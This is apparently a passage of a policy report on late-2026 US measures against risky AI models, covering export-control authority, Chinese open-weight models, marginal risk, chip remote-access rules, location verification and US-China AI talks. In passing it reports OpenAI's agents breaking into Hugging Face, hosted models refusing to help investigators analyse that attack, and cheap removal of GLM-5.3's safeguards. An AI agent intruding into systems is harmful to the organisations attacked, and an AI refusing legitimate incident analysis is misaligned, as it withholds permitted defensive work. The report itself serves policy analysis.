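The department must also show that an export takes place. Under its rules, a company exports something by sending it abroad or by releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code, the question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the programmer never receives the model's weights or design. In 2016, the department explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology inside it, and that merely potential access does not count as a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

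The department could reply that distillation makes access to a model nearly as good as possession. Harvard Law Review compares this to software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into object code that people mostly cannot read. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation is arguably a similar case. Because distillation also takes a very large number of answers, it might justify limiting high-volume foreign accounts, but probably not banning a single question from a user in Toronto.

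The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a model's individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. A government could use this theory against a model that gave foreigners instructions for building a missile guidance system. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any such answers.

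Treasury sanctions reach further, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the law behind them protects "informational materials", which include books, films and arguably the text a model writes. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, argued that model text is protected when it sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until a government tries to impose controls again.

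Congress could remove the doubt by giving officials an explicit power. Anthropic supports this in principle and wants a statutory process with clear technical standards. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a law would give the government firm control over models hosted by American companies, but much less control over models released as files that anyone can copy.

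### The dispute over Chinese open weights

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while the government was keeping Fable 5 offline. A model capable of hacking thus became available without its owner's supervision while the public had no access to one with strong safeguards. The American debate became much more intense in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The release shook investors' confidence that the American lead would last, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

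On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models. He also said it had trained on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Some officials considered restricting open weights. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing The New York Times, reports that the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models rather than all of them.

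Twenty-five companies, investors and foundations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, responded at once with an open letter on 24 July warning against premature restrictions. According to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argued that open weights help small companies compete and let many researchers look for flaws, and that a ban would drive innovation overseas. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later.

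Nearly every signatory had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and Microsoft and Google rent out access to open ones. OpenAI had signed the letter, but the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. These interests make the number of signatures weak evidence, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

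On 4 August, officials told the leading American companies in a closed meeting that the new federal testing scheme would not cover open-weight models. This was a defeat for Amodei, who wants compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that any regulatory system would be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption.

The exemption made less difference than it might seem to, because the scheme was voluntary and Z.ai had little reason to show an unreleased model to the NSA. Once weights are public, the government can test them without permission, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But these tests come after publication, when it is too late for government action to help.

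On 18 September, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced two bills with Republican partners, according to MeriTalk. One deals with Chinese open-weight models in government, and the other with testing models before release. In October, the government barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

On 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation in which they questioned three American companies. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had deployed several Chinese model families, and Anysphere had built the main coding model of its programming tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies said they chose models for their cost, speed, performance and flexibility (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). American models could cost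 up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

The House Committee on Homeland Security compares this to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone companies, mostly small and rural, kept buying it despite official warnings because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear that models will be even harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

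The report's 12 recommendations come under five headings:

- build an American alternative
- find out which models are in use
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- punish illicit extraction from American models
- set lasting rules and work with allies

The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want to stop local authorities and others from buying such models with federal cybersecurity grants. They do not propose a general ban on private companies using Chinese models.

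Uren finds the report vague about the security risks to these companies. It warns that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour, but that is true of any model. DoorDash already treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks each file against its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. These precautions would limit the damage from a hidden flaw in a Chinese or American model. The committees also worry about dependence, which these precautions would not reduce. Cursor told the committees it might phase out its Chinese models for geopolitical reasons.

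The main American measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing scheme | Let developers submit closed models for government tests | Running; voluntary and unpublished |
| DeepSeek order | Keep DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems | Made public in October |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act | Bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, and agencies from buying software that relies on them | Introduced 1 October; in committee |
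| American AI Security Act | Require an NSA review before the release of powerful models | Introduced 10 November; in committee |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify and consider sanctions on companies that distil American models without permission | House proposal |
| House committees' report | Make 12 recommendations to Congress and the administration | Published 20 November; not binding |

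Like the FRONTIER Act, the bills will expire in January unless the present Congress passes them. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, joined the companies that had urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It argued that many industries benefit from the lower costs.

### What one more published model adds

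Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model adds to what people already face from closed models and other existing technology. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, assessed marginal risk in its July 2024 report to the president on open weights. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

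Suppose criminals with existing tools break into 100 companies a year, and a newly published model would raise the number to 103. The model's marginal risk is the three additional break-ins a year, and a government that blamed it for all 103 would greatly overestimate what a ban could achieve. If the new model is no better than one people can already download, its marginal risk is close to zero.

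The test can also hide a large change, because it compares each release only with the risk just before it. If ten developers each publish a slightly better model, and each model adds three break-ins a year, every developer can correctly call its own contribution small, even though the yearly total has risen from 100 to 130. A government should therefore also compare current risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

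Anthropic used the same reasoning against the June directive when it argued that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. If that is true, withdrawing Fable because of those flaws removed very little risk. By that standard, GLM-5.3 was a much more serious case, because it wrote exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, which criminals could not simply sign up to use. According to the House committees, someone with a few thousand dollars of compute can also remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

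There is less evidence that this ability has led to more attacks. In the well-documented cases from 2026, criminals mostly used hosted models, so they already had good tools. One possible exception is an attacker who breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. The House committees, citing public reports, write that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the attacker may have used that service rather than running the weights privately.

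The test also has to count the benefits of publication. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Investigators have to handle malicious code and stolen data, which a hosted model's safeguards can't easily distinguish from an attacker's work.

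NTIA's conclusion probably still holds for most open-weight models, which add little to what is already available. It is much weaker for the few models that can write working exploits, at least when those models first appear. In biology, the evidence is too old to show whether the conclusion holds. Even where the marginal risk is high, an American rule helps only if it changes what a Chinese developer publishes or what an attacker can obtain.

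### Whom each option would stop

A general ban on Chinese open-weight models would stop law-abiding American companies from using them. It would not stop a ransomware gang abroad, or one in the United States that already breaks more serious laws. The ban would heavily burden new companies. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote in July that nearly half of the founders in one survey used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council adds that lawmakers would have to decide whether a ban covers a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a version hosted in Europe.

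Supporters can answer that banning only one or two models with exceptional hacking ability would leave most start-ups unaffected. It would also stop American cloud companies from renting out those models, which would hinder criminals who cannot afford the hardware to run them. The ban would need frequent updates, because each model has successors and altered copies. It is easier to defend than a general ban, but it would mostly inconvenience attackers who depend on American companies.

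A procurement ban such as the CHINA FIREWALL Act would affect federal agencies and their suppliers, but it would not stop people who want to attack them from obtaining a model. There is little evidence that Chinese models secretly harm their users, but a government does not need proof of sabotage to be careful with its own data. China made a similar choice when it told state employers to keep OpenClaw off office computers. Removing a model before it spreads through government systems is also cheaper than replacing it later, as the United States learned with Huawei. The hardest part may be finding out what the software relies on, since the seller of a finished product may not know which model its supplier started from.

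Governments could also place duties on hosting companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they apply at the right chokepoints, the few places through which many users must pass. Sites such as Hugging Face, which store the model files, could serve as chokepoints, as could cloud companies, which run models for customers who lack the chips.

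A file-hosting site could refuse to store a dangerous model, which would stop some casual users. Others would find a copy on a Chinese site or a file-sharing network. If the site identified copies by their hashes, someone could evade the check by changing a single number in the weights. Rules for cloud companies are more promising, because few people own enough chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3. The rules could require these companies to check customers' identities and watch for signs of an attack. This would weaken the privacy that many honest customers want from open weights, and it would not stop a gang that owns enough chips, uses a foreign provider or runs a smaller model.

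Under the American AI Security Act, any developer subject to American law would give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

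Z.ai and Moonshot could keep publishing from China without waiting. If open-weight models are four months behind, delaying American releases by 60 days for review could halve that public lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the American laboratory would still have the better model in private and Chinese developers would have to wait longer to distil it. The government could also use the review to anticipate what open-weight models may be able to do a few months later, because new hacking abilities have usually appeared first in American models. For an American company that plans to publish its weights, the review is also the last chance to prevent a mistake, since published weights can't be recalled.

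Penalties for distillation target the developers who supply many outside builders. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models. Officials would then consider sanctioning those companies or adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October.

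Adding a company to the Entity List might not achieve much, since Z.ai was already on it when it published GLM-5.3. Sanctions could still hurt a company that wants American customers or investors, but they would not remove the knowledge it had already gained. Technical measures may be quicker. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a method they could use to extract the model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about suspected distillation. Determined developers can look for other methods, but blocking each one makes collecting answers slower or more expensive.

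The last option is to pay for better American open models. The House committees propose a national initiative that would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade instead of a subsidy. Laboratories would get the protection from competition law that they want in order to cooperate against theft and distillation, and in return they would promise to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. A Senate bill would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026).

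Subsidies would persuade companies like Airbnb to switch to American models without forbidding them anything. They would not keep capable models from attackers, who could download the American models too. Supporters can reply that a model adds little risk if it is no better at hacking than those already in circulation. But companies will switch only if the American model is better or cheaper at ordinary work, and programming skill is closely related to hacking skill. The Manhattan Institute itself thinks only a narrow range of models would be both attractive and safe enough to publish. Subsidies are probably still the best option for reducing American dependence on China, because they give companies a reason to switch.

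### What if Chinese developers stop publishing?

Unlike Washington, the Chinese government and Chinese companies can withhold a Chinese model before anyone downloads it. There are some signs that they may want to. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

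These signs suggest different motives. A licence that makes large companies pay brings in money, but a criminal can ignore it. Withholding the weights altogether would keep the model from criminals unless someone stole them, but it would also reduce the influence that China's leaders want from open models. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, and state investors help to cover the developers' losses.

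If the best Chinese models did become closed, outside builders would fall further behind as the leading laboratories improved, unless developers elsewhere published comparable weights. The outside builders would still have GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and could improve them with fine-tuning and better scaffolds. American companies that had built products on Chinese models would stop getting free successors, as the House committees fear. Access to the new closed models would be easier to control, but Beijing would decide who could use them.

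## Can limits on computing power hold outside builders back?

Limits on computing power can slow down the companies that train large open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, and so delay the models everyone else can download. They do little to stop people who already have a model, because running or fine-tuning one takes far fewer chips than training it. In November 2026, the US government extended its chip controls to companies that rent chips instead of buying them. The rule applies only to companies from listed countries that rent the capacity of more than about 750 chips.

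### Why chips are easier to control than software

Chips are easier to track than model weights, which anyone with the file can copy and send abroad at almost no cost. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and the manufacturer knows how many it has sold. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. It takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips to exceed the limit in the new rule, and the 95 servers that hold them would draw close to a megawatt of electricity at full load.

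Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC needs to print the finest patterns. American export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the Commerce Department can restrict sales between two foreign companies.

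AI developers don't need to own advanced chips, because they can rent computing power over the internet. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the restriction to Chinese companies' purchases in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers, who apparently broke no rule by using it.

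### The remote-access rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Yemen.

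The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A Thai start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen therefore counts as Chinese. A customer from an unlisted country can also trigger the rule if it trains models for a Chinese company. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

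These duties continue after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia that serves local banks starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory, its operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide these applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

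Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American-owned recipients in the five added countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The rule also formally removed the unenforced 2025 control on model weights.

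### What 750 chips can train

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Under the limit of 12 million TPP, a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s, with a TPP of about 54,000 each, are enough.

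Chips rarely run at their peak speed during training, because they sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish. At 40% of peak, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Renting the chips for those 90 days would cost about $2.5 million to $4.9 million, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The table shows how long the same chips would take to perform the computation in some of the training runs and legal thresholds discussed earlier.

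| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Five-person team's fine-tuning | 3 × 10²¹ | Under 3 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | About 7 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 13 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 7 years |
| Californian threshold | 10²⁶ | Over 10 years |

These times would be roughly half as long if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, which some developers do for much of the work. The limit would therefore keep a company from competing with OpenAI's newest models, but not from training a good one. The rule limits how many chips a company can use at once but not for how long, so given enough time, a Chinese laboratory could train a model like Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5.

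A laboratory also needs chips for experiments. OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. At the same ratio, developing Kimi K2.5 would have occupied these chips for about six years. Chinese developers may need fewer experiments, since they can learn from published research and from other models' answers. The compute needed to train a model of a given quality also keeps falling, so unless BIS lowers the limit, the same 757 chips will produce a better model each year.

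### Whom the rule misses

The rule applies to a company based on where it is headquartered. A ransomware gang in an unlisted country can rent as many chips as it can pay for, and so can a hobbyist in Spain. Some dangerous builders, such as the missile cell in northern Yemen and the Russian team that wrote software for a drone swarm, come from listed countries. But neither is known to have used more than a few copies of a model, and nothing suggests that either needed close to 757 chips.

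Chinese companies may also still be able to rent chips in the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule covers exports and changes of use in foreign countries, and these chips have never been exported. The rule does cover American cloud companies' data centres abroad.

Limits on computing power affect gangs and hobbyists mostly indirectly. If companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have to wait for chips, the next strong open-weight model may come out later. But a shortage could also encourage these companies to release weights, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers has a reason to let others run its models. It also has a reason to design models that need less hardware.

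### The dispute over legal authority

The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly let the department control access to chips through the cloud. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS believed it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

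BIS now argues that it is regulating what people do with exported chips. Export law covers transfers within a foreign country, including changes in an item's use, so on this view a Malaysian operator that starts serving a Chinese laboratory has made a transfer even though no chip has moved. This argument is stronger than the one behind the June directive against Anthropic, because the chips left the United States or came under American rules when they were made, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers never received the model. It is weaker against an operator that bought its chips years ago, when the Commerce Department's published advice said that renting out computing power was outside these rules.

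BIS also claims that part of the prohibition has existed since 2023, under a rule that requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in a listed country. BIS now says this rule always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power, and tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a reasonable defence.

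Congress could settle much of this through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers discussed adding parts of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the bill, and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The latest version of the act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Like the remote-access rule, the act targets a country, so it would not affect a criminal elsewhere who rents a few chips.

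The act would also limit the administration's freedom to make exceptions. A limit on renting chips achieves little if the Commerce Department also lets companies buy them in large numbers. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than a thousand times the 758 H200s that would exceed the limit for renting. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

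### Megaspeed and the search for missing chips

Customer checks work only if the chips are where their owner says they are. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought large numbers of chips from Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that put the deals at $12 billion. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether some of the chips had gone to China.

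In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. By then Megaspeed had become a political scandal, because the press had reported that American officials suspected a former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless.

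Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Being listed makes it very hard for the company to get more American technology, but does not recover the chips it already has. The listing also shows how slowly the department can act, even in a case it has been investigating for two years.

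The Chip Security Act, another bill in the defence talks, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. A company can do this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which shows that the answer came from that chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

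A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network can also cause it. A smuggler could keep the chip off the internet, so the seller would have to treat no answer as a warning and send an inspector. The check also can't identify who is using the chip. A data centre could keep every chip in Singapore, rent all of them to a Chinese laboratory and still pass. In November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That could help investigators discover missing chips within days instead of reconstructing old shipments from sales records.

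### Should cloud companies identify every customer?

Cloud companies could make it harder for criminals to rent chips anonymously. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to record their foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department never finished the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement, although the customer checks were based on a different order, which he had signed in 2021.

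The proposal's reporting duty concerned large training runs, so it might have revealed a foreign laboratory building a rival to GPT-5, but it would not have revealed a gang running a downloaded model. The identity checks also applied to small customers and could have given police a name to start from after an attack, which would have made arrests more likely.

Criminals could try to get around the checks by renting through a front company or by using stolen keys to get into other people's cloud accounts, as they already do with AI accounts. The proposal did not cover customers in the United States or foreign providers that do not resell American services. Honest customers would have to give up some privacy. Identity checks are probably still more useful against criminals than the November rule, because they don't depend on a customer's nationality or on the customer renting hundreds of chips.

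### Using a model takes few chips

The eight B300 chips that can hold Kimi K3 have a combined TPP of about 432,000, or 3.6% of the limit in the November rule. Even 64 of them, enough to serve many users, would reach only 29% of the limit. A government that wanted to stop people from running Kimi K3 would have to control clusters so small that thousands of ordinary companies own them. Smaller models run on consumer hardware, which is even harder to control.

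The five-person team's fine-tuning would take about 32 hours on 64 H100s, which have less than a tenth of the permitted capacity. Larger improvements, such as the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, take more computing power, but Z.ai has not disclosed how much.

Chips limit how many agents a builder can run at once, so controls that kept chips scarce and expensive could limit the number of attacks. Such controls would also make it more expensive for hospitals and software companies to use agents to find their own security flaws.

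### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Anyone who can get around the controls can profit from doing so. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can directly count the chips that were successfully smuggled. If the chips were H100s, even the lowest figure would be 13 times the number needed to exceed the new rule's limit.

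Smuggled chips are less useful than legal ones. The buyer pays more and cannot rely on the maker for repairs. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips to work together for months, and the buyer may struggle to get that many into one building. But running an agent takes only one server or a few, so a small amount of smuggling can supply a criminal group that has lost access to legal sellers.

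China also makes its own chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of the H100's peak speed, although it is harder to use for training. In June 2025, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all 200,000 were 910Cs, they would have the processing performance of about 160,000 H100s, more than 200 times the limit. Output has probably grown since then. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, but it does not stop Chinese factories from making them.

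Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers can improve their models with better algorithms and less hardware. But Chatham House accepts that controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. An efficient developer can still do more with ten times as many chips, so the controls can slow a company down even if they cannot stop it from eventually reaching a given level of ability.

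### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips compare results after every step, and a step can take anywhere from about a second or less to several seconds. The chips need extremely fast connections, so developers put them close together. In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then share only the changes to their copies, average them and continue from the result. Ordinary internet connections can be fast enough for this, especially if the sites compress the changes.

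Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind that volunteers and small companies had publicly documented by the spring of 2026. Its participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, without a central organisation deciding who could join. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twelfth of what Kimi K2.5 took. Covenant-72B scored about the same on a common test of general knowledge as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, so it was no substitute for the best models people could already download.

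Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing power used in decentralised projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs. The decentralised projects were still about a thousand times smaller. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. It seems unlikely to close that soon. The early projects were tiny and could grow quickly by adding a few servers, but to keep up the pace, later ones would have to persuade the owners of hundreds of thousands of expensive chips to lend them for months.

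A company with money could make better use of the method than volunteers could. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and trains one model on all 7,000. No operator exceeds the limit alone. The November rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are digitally linked to share their work, so BIS could argue that the laboratory needed a licence. But each operator would see only its own 700 chips and might not know that the other nine were involved.

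## Can rival states agree to keep capable AI from non-state actors?

An American licence or chip limit cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so keeping capable models from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists would take an agreement between the two countries. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The two governments have since agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have announced no commitment to keep models from anyone.

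### From a protocol to an incident channel

China and the United States had last held official talks on AI risks in May 2024, before a two-year freeze. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, those talks helped to produce an agreement later that year on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

It ended when President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 14 May, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would agree on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as Avcioglu (2026) reports. Anthropic had recently revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding security flaws, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt financial markets, according to AsiaOne.

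Only the American side described the plan this way, and only in spoken remarks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but does not mention AI. When a reporter asked about AI five days after the interview, a Chinese spokesman replied that the presidents had agreed to launch a "government-to-government dialogue", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

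Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. On 21 July, they were still two months away, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo predicted that a first meeting would at most agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

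The delay mattered because the models kept spreading. By the time officials met in September, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download and whose hacking ability was much like the one that had alarmed officials in May.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks did not cover controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

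President Xi Jinping then came to Washington, and this time both governments issued written statements. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House statement was similar but called the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what one government would tell the other. In the reported wording, neither government promised to keep models from non-state actors.

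In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the incident channel was still not operating, and senior officials relied on direct contact with each other, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). According to VOA, three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would deal with misuse of the technology. Bessent's original aim had therefore become one of several subjects for discussion.

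Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

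*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Bessent described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In the same interview, Bessent called staying ahead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In May, he had hoped China would help keep such models from attackers.

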